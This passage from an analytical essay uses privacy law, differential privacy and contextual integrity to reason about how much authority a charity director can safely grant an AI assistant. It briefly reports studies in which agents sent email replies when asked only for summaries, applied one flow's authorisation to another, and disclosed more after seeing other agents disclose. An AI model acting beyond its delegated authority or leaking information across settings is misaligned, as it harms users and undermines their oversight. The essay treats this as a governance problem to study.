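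The paradox makes any particular limit look arbitrary, but limits can still be useful. A limit of 20 may work as well as one of 19 or 21 if the director keeps to it. Unlike a court, she can choose a number without persuading anyone that it is right, and if she keeps a list of grants, she knows before making the next one whether it would exceed the limit. The officer on day two can't know what other people will do later. The director would be in a similar position only if the treasurer could also make grants to the assistant without telling her.

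Kerr's question about what counts together is much harder for her, because "order stationery" and "run the office" are each one grant. A limit on the number of grants would encourage her to write a few broad ones, which would give the assistant more authority than many narrow ones. Money is easier to count, but a monthly cap has Kagan's clock problem. With a cap of $1,500, the assistant could pay a fraudster $1,500 on 31 March and another $1,500 the next morning. A limit on the number of grants also wouldn't alert her that the assistant can both approve suppliers and pay them, since that takes only two grants.

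### Reserving a kind of decision

The director could instead follow *Chatrie* and reserve a whole kind of decision for herself. If only she can approve suppliers, the fake printing firm gets nothing. The sorites argument can't start because even one approval by anyone else is forbidden, so she never has to decide how many would be too many.

The drawback is that she also forbids harmless delegation. Suppose the charity adds 60 suppliers a year, and 58 of them are firms such as the electricity company that the assistant would have handled well. At five minutes each, she spends almost five hours a year on approvals that didn't need her, which is worth it to prevent the fraud. Reserving the decision about who gets a hearing would take far more of her time, because she would have to read all the mail again and would lose most of the benefit of having an assistant. Reserving a kind of decision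 works best when the decisions are serious and fairly rare.

A milder version is closer to the law. Under *Chatrie*, police can still obtain location data, but their request is a search, for which they generally need a warrant. The director could likewise let the assistant propose suppliers but approve each one herself, which would take less time than doing the research. This helps only if she examines the proposals.

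The approval would also have to be specific. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, objected that the warrant in *Chatrie* let officers decide for themselves whose data to examine more closely. They first asked for further data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. If the director approved "whatever printers we need for the spring appeal", she would give the assistant much the same discretion.

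Alito's point about boundaries applies here too. The director might reserve the approval of new suppliers for herself but let the assistant update the details of existing ones. A fraudster could then pose as the charity's printing company and ask the assistant to change its bank account number. The assistant would end up paying the fraudster without adding a new supplier. The director would do better to define the reserved kind of decision by its effect, so that no money goes to an account that a person hasn't approved. Some cases would still be doubtful, such as a refund to a donor, but she can settle them once instead of revisiting the boundary with every payment.

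### What the assistant has done and what it could do

We could also judge the assistant's authority by applying Kagan's database argument. Police took two hours of data, but the Court cared about the much larger record they could choose from. Similarly, the assistant's past payments may matter less than the payments it could make.

Suppose the charity has $150,000 in the bank. Last month the assistant paid 40 invoices of $200, or $8,000. Because it can also approve suppliers and has no monthly cap, it could have made 750 such payments and emptied the account. The director would see an accurate total of $8,000 in its monthly summary but learn little about how much authority it holds. If she sees only past payments, she could reasonably conclude that she has delegated very little.

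The comparison isn't exact, because under *Chatrie* police conducted a search when they obtained the data, not when Google built the database. Kerr quotes an earlier ruling in which the Court said it had never treated "potential, as opposed to actual, invasions of privacy" as searches. The size of the database helps explain why a small actual intrusion counted as a search, but the Court didn't hold that an unused database violates anyone's rights. By analogy, the assistant's ability to empty the account is a good reason to take a small unauthorised payment seriously, but we'd need another argument to show that the ability wrongs the charity before the assistant uses it.

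Judging authority by the worst use someone could make of it can also make ordinary delegation look alarming. A treasurer who can sign cheques could empty the account, but charities accept this because they know the treasurer, audit the accounts and can take them to court if they steal. The director may have weaker assurances about her AI assistant, but she would still need to compare them with the assurances she accepts for people.

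She can at least reduce what the assistant could do without interfering with its work. Google's users had already left a record of where they had been, but most of what the assistant could do hasn't happened yet and depends on permissions she can still change. Capping its payments at $10,000 a month, down from a possible $150,000, would still leave room for last month's 40 invoices.

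## Adding up small losses: what differential privacy shows

The director can cap her assistant's payments because they are measured in dollars. Privacy has no such obvious unit, and organisations that publish data about people have often judged each release alone, by asking whether anyone could pick out a person in it. Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, gives each release a number, written epsilon (ε), that limits how much one person's data can change what the release shows. These numbers can be added up across releases, unlike the guarantees of some other privacy methods.

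### Two hospitals and one patient

A hospital that publishes patient records can remove the names, but a postcode, an age and a nationality may still be enough to identify someone. Under *k-anonymity*, every record in a table must share such details with at least *k* − 1 others. The hospital can achieve this by making the details vaguer, for example replacing an age of 28 with "under 30". It leaves the diagnoses exact because researchers need them.

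Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals in the same city that each publish such a table. Alice is 28, lives in postcode 13012 and has recently visited both. Her employer knows this but not why she went, so he looks up the rows that could be hers.

| Table | Rows that fit Alice | Conditions in those rows |
|---|---|---|
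| First hospital | 4 people under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (twice) |
| Second hospital | 6 people under 35 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (twice), cancer (twice) |

If he treats the rows as equally likely, Alice has a one-in-four chance of having AIDS based on the first table and a one-in-six chance based on the second. But AIDS is the only condition in both tables, so if she went to both hospitals about the same illness, he knows what it is. Each hospital followed the rule, and neither could have found the problem by checking only its own table.

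Ganta and colleagues then tried this on two real census datasets, treating people's occupations as the secret. From each dataset they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and made each sample *k*-anonymous with *k* set to 5. Comparing the two samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in one dataset and about 60 percent in the other. The test slightly favored the attacker by assuming that he knew who was in both samples and could always find a person's group. With one way of forming the groups, a simple rule for finding a person's group worked about 70 percent of the time.

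Larger groups protected more people but made the data vaguer. Stricter rules requiring varied secret values within each group didn't solve the problem either, since two varied lists may still share only one entry. Ganta and colleagues don't call this a flaw in *k*-anonymity, because its designers never meant it to cover independent releases. That is fair, but it doesn't help Alice, who has no say in how many hospitals publish data about her.

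### Too many accurate answers

A hospital that keeps its table private and answers only questions about totals also fails to protect privacy if its answers are too accurate, as Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, some of whom have a certain illness. Anyone may name a group of patients and ask how many of them are ill. To protect individuals, the hospital gives answers that are wrong by up to 5. An attacker asks about every possible group, then searches for a list that marks each patient as ill or not ill and fits every answer to within 5. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits.

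His list may contain a few mistakes. One of the groups the hospital gave an answer for consists of exactly the ill patients whom the list marks as healthy. According to the list, nobody in that group is ill, but in fact everyone is. Zero and the size of the group are therefore both within 5 of the hospital's answer, so the group has at most 10 members. By the same argument, the list marks at most 10 healthy patients as ill, so it is right about at least 980 of the 1,000.

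Nobody could ask about all 2<sup>1000</sup> groups, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that if the errors are well below the square root of the number of patients (about 32 here), an attacker can recover nearly all the records from a feasible number of randomly chosen groups. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* summarizes this as a law that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" inevitably destroy privacy. A hospital may still be able to protect privacy by giving rougher answers or answering fewer questions, but it needs to know how much each answer reduces privacy.

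### What epsilon limits

Differential privacy puts a number on that cost. Let *D* be a database and *D*′ the same database with one person's record added or removed. Let *M* be a procedure that publishes something about a database, with some randomness in the result. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set *R* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *R*].

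The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped, so one person's record can neither raise nor lower the chance of any result by more than a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. Suppose some results of a health study would lead an insurer to raise Alice's premiums, and the chance of such a result is 10 percent if she stays out. If she takes part, the chance is at most about 11 percent. With an ε of 1, it could be as high as about 27 percent.

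A hospital can meet the definition by adding random noise to its answers. Because one patient changes a count by at most one, noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough for a count, if it is drawn from a suitable distribution. At an ε of 0.1, the published number of flu patients would be off by about ten on average. That hardly matters for a city with 50,000 cases, but it makes the figure for a village with twelve nearly useless.

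Differential privacy limits only what Alice's own record contributes to the study's findings. A pharmacy could use those findings to guess at her health even if she took no part, so differential privacy does little about Mühlhoff's complaint that other people's data can expose her.

### A hundred questions

Suppose the hospital answers 100 questions, each with an ε of 0.1. According to the basic composition theorem, the losses add, so all the answers together have an ε of at most 10. This is because the chance of getting two particular answers is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If Alice's record can change each of these by a factor of at most *e*<sup>0.1</sup>, it can change the product by a factor of at most *e*<sup>0.2</sup>. After 100 answers the limit is *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, which is too large to guarantee Alice much privacy.

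Repeated answers can add up to a real loss of privacy. If someone asks for the same count 100 times and the hospital adds fresh noise each time, the errors largely cancel out, and the average of the answers will usually be within about three patients of the truth.

Smith (2025), in *Advanced Composition*, explains that 10 is the best total anyone can prove under the strict definition, but that a slightly weaker one allows a smaller total. The weaker definition adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality, which is roughly the chance that the limit fails. Alice's record makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so over many questions the losses partly cancel. The total then grows more like the distance covered by someone who steps left or right at random, which increases with the square root of the number of steps. For *k* questions, the advanced composition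 theorem, which *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) credits to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, gives a total of

ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(*e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1).

With 100 questions, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, the first term is about 4.80 and the second about 1.05, so the total is about 5.85 instead of the simple sum of 10. The first term covers the random steps and the second a small average drift. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, later found the exact worst case, which is lower still, so 5.85 is a safe overestimate. The advanced formula gives a lower total than the simple sum only from the 29th question on. For ten questions, it gives 1.62, compared with a simple sum of 1.

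Both theorems depend on each answer's limit holding whatever else the observer knows. In the hospitals' tables, Alice was safe only while her employer couldn't rule out heart disease and viral infection, and the second table let him rule out both. Differential privacy doesn't rely on the observer's ignorance in this way, because the limit on each answer already allows for anything he might know, including earlier answers, voter lists and office gossip. Ganta and colleagues point out that each hospital can therefore design its own release without keeping track of everyone else's. But Alice's total still rises with every release, and there may be nobody adding it up.

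### Rating a grant by the most it could add

All of this concerns information, and applying it to decision authority takes a new argument. The closest published parallel is *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026), which proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together. Checking each agent alone therefore can't rule out that the pair will reach it. In the smallest example, two capabilities that are harmless apart together unlock a third, forbidden one. Spera accepts that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades, and claims only to have worked out the theory for AI agents. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6 percent had a step that depended on more than one earlier capability, but this figure doesn't measure how many of those dependencies are dangerous. The theorem also treats a forbidden capability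 as either reachable or not, so it doesn't provide the amounts a director would need to keep a running total.

Let *h*(*S*) be the worst loss the assistant could cause with the set of rights *S*, so that *h* of no rights is zero. This example counts only money that goes in one month to parties no person has approved. Suppose the bank limits the assistant to forty payments of $200. An assistant that can only pay approved suppliers scores zero, and so does one that can only approve them, but an assistant that can do both scores $8,000. The sum of the separate scores is therefore not a limit on the combined loss. Adding the scores fails for the same reason as *k*-anonymity, since each score is correct only if the assistant has no other rights.

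Differential privacy suggests that the director rate each grant by the most it could add to any set of other rights, rather than by what it could do alone. For a grant *g*, the rating *r*(*g*) is the largest value of *h*(*T* with *g*) − *h*(*T*) over every set *T* of other rights that the assistant might hold.

The sum of these ratings is a valid limit on the worst loss. An assistant with no rights has a worst loss of zero. If its grants are added one at a time, each raises the worst loss by at most its rating, because the rating is the most that grant could add to any set of rights. The worst loss with all the grants is the sum of these increases, so it can't exceed the sum of the ratings. The order of the grants doesn't matter, and once the director has the ratings, she doesn't need to know which grants are dangerous together.

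### What the safe rating costs

The right to pay suppliers and the right to approve them are now each rated at $8,000, because either one would add that much to the possible loss if the assistant already had the other. The limit is therefore $16,000, twice the loss that could really happen.

The gap widens when a harm needs more grants. Suppose the director would notice a fraud at the end of the month unless the assistant both sorts her mail and writes her summary, in which case the fraud could continue for a year. The worst loss over the year is then $96,000 with all four grants, and $8,000 if the assistant can pay and approve suppliers but can't hide the fraud.

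| Grant | Worst loss alone | Most it could add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) sort mail | $0 | $88,000 |
| (d) pay approved suppliers | $0 | $96,000 |
| (e) approve suppliers | $0 | $96,000 |
| (f) write the summary | $0 | $88,000 |
| Sum | $0 | $368,000 |

The new limit is valid, but $368,000 is more than twice what the charity has in the bank. Sorting mail, which had seemed minor, now rates almost as high as making payments. Drafting replies and scheduling meetings still rate zero on this measure, but they might rate higher if the director also counted the harm to people who never get a hearing. If a rule let her make minor grants freely, very few grants would qualify as minor.

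The advanced composition theorem doesn't solve this problem. It gives a smaller total loss because random losses partly cancel, but a fraudster who has found a way to get paid won't randomly offset his own gains.

She could get a tighter limit by assigning the whole $8,000 to the right to pay and nothing to the right to approve, which gives exactly the right total for the pair. She would be assuming from the start that the approved list offers no protection, so she would have counted the full risk before letting the assistant edit the list. But to divide the amount sensibly, she has to know which grants combine, and she had hoped the ratings would save her from working that out.

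Even with the ratings, she has to do that work. To find the most that one of her six grants could add, she has to consider all 32 sets of the other five. Differential privacy avoids such a search because the noise a hospital adds to its answer guarantees the limit, whatever an observer already knows.

A limit outside the assistant's control can do something similar for authority. If the bank lets the assistant send no more than $1,000 a month, and no grant allows it to change that setting, then no grant can add more than $1,000 to the monthly loss. The director can be sure of this without examining any combinations of grants. Like noise, the cap makes the system less useful, because the assistant could no longer pay all forty invoices. The director could also decide that the assistant will never hold the right to approve suppliers. She would then consider only sets of grants without that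 right, and the rating for paying approved suppliers would fall from $8,000 to zero. Whether a grant is minor can therefore depend on what she has firmly ruled out, and if she later relaxes the rule, she has to rate every other grant again.

### A budget does not choose its own size

Dollars can measure the financial loss in this example but not the harm to the former employee whose complaint nobody read, and no agreed unit of authority covers both. The director could keep separate totals for money and for people turned away, but she would have no way to convert one into the other. Scoring every grant from one to ten would give her a single total, but it would mostly reflect how she chose the scores. Epsilon doesn't really solve this problem for privacy either, because it measures how much a record can change the results, not how much that would hurt. An ε of 0.1 means the same for a running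 pace as for an AIDS diagnosis.

Even with a good unit, somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. A privacy budget is a total ε that an organisation divides among the things it wants to publish. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* describes composition theorems as the accounting rules for this budget and calls the division a value judgement. Suppose a hospital has a total ε of 1 and 100 counts to publish. If it divides the budget equally and uses the basic theorem, each count is off by 100 on average. If it gives half the budget to the number of cancer patients, that count is off by only about 2 on average, but each of the other 99 is off by almost 200. The theorem allows both divisions, so the hospital has to decide whether a more accurate cancer count is worth making the others less accurate.

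The US Census Bureau has long fought in public over the size of such errors. It adopted differential privacy for detailed results of the 2020 census because more computing power and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made it easier to identify people in anonymous statistics. According to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), early tests led many users to fear that the data would be unusable. Alabama officials sued to block the method, but the case ended without a ban, and states used the noisy figures to draw their voting districts. America First Legal later sued to keep the Bureau's privacy methods out of the 2030 census, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026).

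In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, declared by order that any use of added noise was inconsistent with its policies. It told the Bureau to prefer "coarsening", which means publishing vaguer figures, such as rounded numbers and ranges. The order took effect immediately, without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The Bureau interprets the ban as covering all formally private methods, according to The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026). A department spokesperson told NPR, in a story carried by MTPR, that indiscriminate noise had cast doubt on the integrity of the department's statistics. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy when he was the Bureau's chief scientist, said coarsening was certain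 to "drastically" reduce the level of detail in the 2030 redistricting data.

Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* separates the order's directive about methods from its policy choice about acceptable risk. The distinction is useful because a government can reasonably care more about accuracy than the Bureau did, and it could have kept differential privacy and allowed a larger epsilon. By banning the method, the government also gave up the running total of privacy losses. The age bands and shortened postcodes in the two hospitals' tables were coarsening too. The Bureau is better placed than those hospitals because it can compare its own tables before publishing them, but it cannot control what voter lists and data companies add.

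The charity faces the same kind of choice on a smaller scale. A worst-case loss of $1,000 a month might be too much, or it might be worth the hours the assistant saves, and the proof about ratings holds either way. Someone has to pick the figure, as with the seven days in *Carpenter*. It should probably be the trustees, because the assistant saves the director time but the charity bears the loss.

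## Contextual integrity: judging each flow, or each grant, by its setting

Differential privacy ignores what a fact is about and who learns it. Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, starts from these details. It defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its social setting, so a diagnosis may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. The theory needs no unit of privacy and no limit on the total, which would be useful for judging authority too.

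### Five parameters

Nissenbaum wrote *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, where, under older theories, people had little privacy to protect. In her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she rejects the idea that privacy is a right to control personal information or restrict access to it. She writes that people care most about whether information flows appropriately, in a passage reproduced by Internet2, a university technology consortium.

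Many information flows reveal a lot without violating privacy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that tenants give landlords details of their finances and taxpayers report their earnings. She doesn't think either group trades away any privacy.

Five parameters describe a flow: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about (the subject), what type of information it is, and the conditions on which it moves, which Nissenbaum calls the *transmission principle*. Suppose a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she has been feeling faint. She is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the type is a symptom, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the recipient has changed and the doctor has broken the confidence.

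Consent is only one transmission principle. Information can also move because the law requires it, someone buys it, or a judge has issued a warrant. Reciprocity is another principle. Someone in the street can see a passer-by looking but can't see who is watching through a street camera. The two flows therefore differ even if, as people who defend the cameras often say, any passer-by could see what the camera sees.

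The norms come from the setting, such as health care, education or friendship. Nissenbaum defines a setting by people's roles, what they do in those roles and, above all, what the activity is for, rather than by where it happens.

### How to judge a new practice

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* gives a five-step procedure, and Zimmer (2018) describes a version with nine steps. An analyst identifies the setting, describes the flow using the five parameters, finds the norms for such flows, and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaks a norm or no norm covers it, the analyst goes on to evaluate the practice.

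The evaluation covers people's interests, including shifts in power between them, then wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum thinks debates about privacy usually leave out these purposes. For example, weighing employers' interest in knowing which applicants are healthy against applicants' interest in keeping their illnesses private could favor either side. But if patients fear that employers will see their records, some will lie to their doctors or stay away, and health care will work less well for everyone.

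The purposes of a setting can also count against the person the information is about. Nissenbaum thinks the theory may support reporting a contagious disease to health officials against a patient's wishes, so that officials can combine the reports and trace the source. In a close case, she favors existing norms because she presumes they represent a compromise between many interests. A new practice can still be justified if it serves people, values and the setting's purposes better than the existing norms do.

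### When compiling data is wrong

On this theory, a company that compiles data does wrong if it passes information to people, or under conditions, that the norms rule out. The amount of data doesn't matter in itself. Ten shoppers who each glance into a woman's trolley on ten different days are not equivalent to one company that records her trolley on all ten days, because the company is a different recipient and keeps the information. KC and colleagues rely on the same theory when they ask whether a chain of lawful steps has broken the norms of the setting where it began.

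Inferences need their own check because, Nissenbaum argues, an inferred fact is a different type of information from the data behind it, with its own norms. Companies tend to assume instead that if they may use someone's shopping records, they may use whatever they can work out from them. A fitness company, for example, may properly hold a customer's weight and step counts, but if it works out that he has heart disease, the norms for information about heart disease apply, however it found out. She adds that what the raw data can reveal may even justify stricter rules on the data itself.

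Solove and Nissenbaum would both object to the company merging the four records and discovering a woman's illness. Solove would object to what the combination revealed. Nissenbaum could object even if the merged file revealed nothing new, because the woman's purchases, journeys and other details had been moved from their original settings to a company she never dealt with.

Solove and Nissenbaum would probably disagree about a large file that stays in one setting. Suppose a woman has had the same family doctor for thirty years. Her file mentions a broken wrist, some missed appointments, trouble sleeping and slightly abnormal liver tests. The doctor reads it through and suspects that she drinks too much. Each entry seemed innocuous, the entries together reveal something new, and she didn't expect it, so all three of Solove's premises are true. But her health information has reached her own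 doctor, in confidence, for her treatment. That flow conforms to the norms of health care, so Nissenbaum's analysis would find no violation.

Nissenbaum's verdict seems better in the doctor's case, although Solove could answer that he lists privacy problems and doesn't claim that every case is a wrong. Solove's approach looks better for an online shop with fifteen years of a customer's orders. If shops normally keep such records, the file respects contextual integrity until the shop infers something intimate or passes the data on. Solove would give the customer a reason to worry earlier, because of what the file could reveal and the power it gives the shop.

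Another company could also buy the shop and get the file with it. Nissenbaum recognises that takeovers can move data between companies even where the rules forbid them to share it. This is one reason she has become more sympathetic to adding a sixth parameter, use, which the computer scientist Anupam Datta proposed. This parameter would limit what the new owner could do with the file, but the file's size still wouldn't count as a problem.

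### Custom, overlap and novelty

Most legal scholars who use contextual integrity accept it without much criticism. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, found 151 works since 2019 that mention it, and only ten that criticise it and choose another framework. He asks how neutral judges would apply the theory in lawsuits between companies that collect data and people who object, and predicts that over time the companies would win.

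Contextual integrity starts from custom, which companies can change over time. A company that loses in court can change its practice slightly and try again. If it wins, the practice continues, people get used to it, and eventually judges treat it as one of the norms. Nissenbaum accepts that her starting point is conservative, and that critics may think powerful people shaped the customs to suit themselves. She hopes the theory's evaluation step will expose unjust customs as well as harmful new practices.

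In the published procedure for contextual integrity, evaluation begins only when a practice breaks a norm or no norm covers it. An unjust practice that has become the norm conforms to that norm, so the analysis ends before anyone asks whether the practice is just. An analyst could still evaluate it, but she would need some other reason to start.

Settings also overlap. Nissenbaum has compared searching the web to doing research in a library, where readers expect librarians not to tell outsiders what they read. Diamantis doubts that Google would accept the comparison, since it could instead call its users consumers, or products that it offers to advertisers. Each description would bring different norms, and he finds nothing in the theory that a judge could use to choose among them. Other theories have this problem too, since people disagree about what counts as consent, but he thinks they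 leave less room for argument.

An analyst can sometimes deal with overlapping settings by judging each flow according to the person's role in it. A company doctor who examines a driver works for the driver's employer but also has duties to the driver as a patient. He might tell the employer that she is unfit to drive without saying why. This works because people broadly agree on what a company doctor is for, whereas they don't agree on what a search engine is for.

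A completely new practice may have no norms. The usual method, according to Diamantis, is to find an older setting that resembles the new one. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that many practices have no reasonable precursor, and that an analyst can instead evaluate them directly by considering interests, values and purposes. The verdict then depends entirely on how these are weighed. Diamantis considers this far too open-ended, since judges would have to balance freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values without any ranking. He notes that computer scientists have mostly avoided this evaluation. None of the papers in a 2017 survey of their work on contextual integrity had based its technical work on it.

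### Agents that work in many settings

An AI agent with access to someone's email and calendar may deal with her doctor, her employer and her sister in one morning. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that such an agent may carry information from a setting where it is appropriate into one where it isn't, especially if the agent handles both her work and her private life.

Thirty experts discussed these problems in Valencia in March 2026. According to the report on the meeting, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, opinion is divided on whether to revise contextual integrity, supplement it or replace it. Some would discard it because agents' work doesn't yet have well-defined norms. Others think the basic idea is sound but needs new methods. The report also says that agents help shape the norms by which people would judge them.

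*Got a Secret?* (2026) provides some evidence that agents become more likely to treat sensitive details as something they can share after seeing other agents in their group disclose them. If people took agents' usual behaviour as the norm, the standard for what agents may share would loosen as agents disclosed more.

Agents also have trouble keeping settings apart. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave agents messages that involved more than one flow of information. In up to 65 percent of cases, the agents applied authorisation for one flow to another.

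One remedy is to divide the agent's access by setting. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service could stop it from using work documents to fill in a personal form. But *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that several people share, found that partitioning and changes to memory only moved the violations elsewhere. None of the arrangements it tested protected privacy acceptably. The benchmark used synthetic data and cooperative users, so it doesn't show how often such violations happen in real offices.

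These results count more against the agents than against the theory, because researchers can score a leak only if they know which flows were appropriate. *Capable but Careless* (2026), for example, tests whether agents that work across several applications share what a task needs and withhold what the norm for that scenario rules out. The experts who would replace contextual integrity are worried instead about cases where nobody can say in advance what the right answer is.

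### From flows of information to grants of authority

Most research that applies contextual integrity to agents uses it to judge what they disclose. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it to whether an agent should act at all. They describe an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects, and they interpret the transmission principle as the authority the user has delegated. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* had already suggested that the theory could help people determine which decisions an agent may make alone, but it did not redefine the theory's parameters.

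Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian judge particular actions against what the user has delegated. With a grant, the principal must also ask whether to delegate that kind of decision at all. The last column of this table adapts the parameters to her question, which goes beyond their argument.

| Flow of information (Nissenbaum) | Single action (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | Standing grant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | Who grants the authority |
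| Recipient | Who receives the result | Who holds the authority |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | Whom the decisions affect |
| Type of information | What action the request calls for | What kind of decision |
| Transmission principle | What the user has authorised | On what conditions |

The theory's origins give this some support. Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that different social goods should be distributed by different rules. Walzer's goods included money, office and political power, and he objected to people using success in one sphere to gain control of another, as when the rich buy political influence. People have similar everyday norms about who may decide what. A treasurer may choose which bill to pay first but not who gets compassionate leave, and a manager shouldn't judge a complaint about herself.

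Some grants are too vague to compare with any norm. For example, *Overlaying Governance* includes a type called full delegation, in which an agent acts for someone without constraints. Such a grant doesn't specify what kinds of decisions the agent may make or under what conditions.

Permission to operate a web browser is similarly vague, since a click could book a room or cancel an insurance policy. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found no way to set rules for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls. Nissenbaum describes a similar gap in her own theory, where privacy norms don't cover mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates because they seem to have no meaning by themselves.

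The hardest parameter to specify is who holds the authority. Norms about paying a charity's bills developed around human bookkeepers, whom the charity can question, dismiss or sue. An AI assistant fits these norms if a bookkeeper is anyone who does the bookkeeping. But if the role requires a person, every grant of authority to an assistant either breaks a norm or isn't covered by one, and needs evaluation.

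Nissenbaum's discussion of the street camera favours the stricter reading, because she distinguishes a camera from a passer-by who sees the same thing. But evaluating every grant would use up much of the time delegation saves. The charity director might reasonably evaluate the assistant once for each kind of work, then treat it as she would a person in that role.

### Paying a bill and deciding on leave

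Grant (d), to pay invoices up to $200 from approved suppliers, stays within its setting. The director is responsible for spending, the payments affect the charity and its suppliers, and a charity might well let a junior bookkeeper pay small bills on the same terms. If she has accepted the assistant in that role, the grant fits the setting's norms and she doesn't need to examine it further.

Suppose she then adds grant (h), to approve or refuse staff leave. For holidays, this is mostly an extension of scheduling, because the assistant only has to check that enough people will be at work. But suppose an employee asks for three weeks off because her father is dying. That decision is about how the charity treats someone in trouble, and it affects an employee who had no part in making the grant. Staff would normally take such a request to a manager in confidence and expect her to use her judgement.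 The grant breaks that norm, so the director has to evaluate the grant.

The assistant could answer at midnight, and some employees would rather not discuss a death with their boss, but the assistant might refuse someone who needed an exception. Applying one rule to everybody and listening to each person's circumstances are both fair, in different ways. The purpose of the leave probably settles the question. The charity offers it so that people in difficulty will ask for help. If staff expect software to turn them down, some will call in sick or say nothing, much as patients hide symptoms from a doctor they don't trust.

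She doesn't have to withdraw the grant, because she can change its conditions. The assistant could immediately approve requests for up to five days of compassionate leave, but send her any request that is longer or that it would refuse. Nissenbaum claims a similar advantage for privacy rules, which can adjust any of five parameters instead of simply allowing or forbidding a flow.

The assistant also has to follow the new conditions. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a user asked only for a summary of her email, and the agent still sent a reply about half the time. The test used an older model, Llama 3.3, so current assistants may do better. The director would still be safer if the leave system itself prevented the assistant from refusing requests.

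Counting grants would have missed the problem with (h), which is only one more grant, and a cap on payments wouldn't apply to it. Looking at settings also helps with the former employee's complaint, since sorting mail is office work but handling a grievance is a manager's job. The director could have kept such letters for herself if she had asked which settings the mail came from. She would still have had to think of complaints, because the words "sort mail" don't mention them.

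### When every grant respects the norms

Contextual integrity can identify the danger of letting one assistant both approve and pay suppliers, because separation of duties is already a norm in bookkeeping. The director can write that norm into the conditions of each grant. If a setting has no norm about a combination of grants, checking each new grant against the existing norms is still item-by-item review, which can miss the danger of the combination.

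Suppose that over three years she delegates thirty office administration tasks, such as ordering stationery, renewing the insurance, keeping the contact list and drafting the budget. Charities commonly delegate all of these, so each grant conforms and she ends her analysis of it there. By the end of the three years, nobody else at the charity knows when the insurance expires or how the budget fits together. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider include shifts in power in their evaluation, but she never gets to that step for any of the thirty grants.

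Many small charities depend just as heavily on a human office manager, and some of them probably shouldn't. But when an office manager takes holidays, her colleagues have to learn parts of her job, whereas an assistant that is always available gives them no such reason to learn.

The norms may also change as the grants accumulate. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers apply contextual integrity inadequately to language models, notes that social norms are always changing but an analysis uses a snapshot of them. In the first year, the director might have thought it strange to let software draft the budget. By the third, when the assistant does most of the office work and neighbouring charities have similar arrangements, it seems normal. Each grant fits the norms of its time, but comparing it with those norms doesn't show her how far they have moved.

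She could describe all thirty grants as a single practice, in which one AI system runs the charity's whole administration. If no settled norm covers that practice, she would have to evaluate it, and she could ask whether the office would still function if the system failed. But the procedure doesn't specify when to look at the whole arrangement instead of the latest grant. A yearly review by the trustees would settle the timing. If they also wrote down at the start which decisions they wanted people to keep making, they could see later how much their standards had changed.

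## Power without misuse, and where authority differs from data

In a yearly review, the trustees might find that the assistant has made no mistakes and has done everything the director asked, and still think it holds too much power. Some privacy scholars make a similar objection to databases, even when no one has abused the data.

### Kafka instead of Orwell

Journalists, politicians and judges who worried about databases in the 1990s often compared them to Big Brother, the government that spies on everyone in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Solove (2001), in *Privacy and Power*, argues that the comparison fits few of the companies that keep the files. Marketers want to study people's tastes and sell them things, which falls far short of total control. Computers do most of the watching, which he considers less invasive than being watched by a person. Most of the facts collected, such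 as people's hobbies, aren't embarrassing. He calls the possibility that someone will later review and disclose the data "remote".

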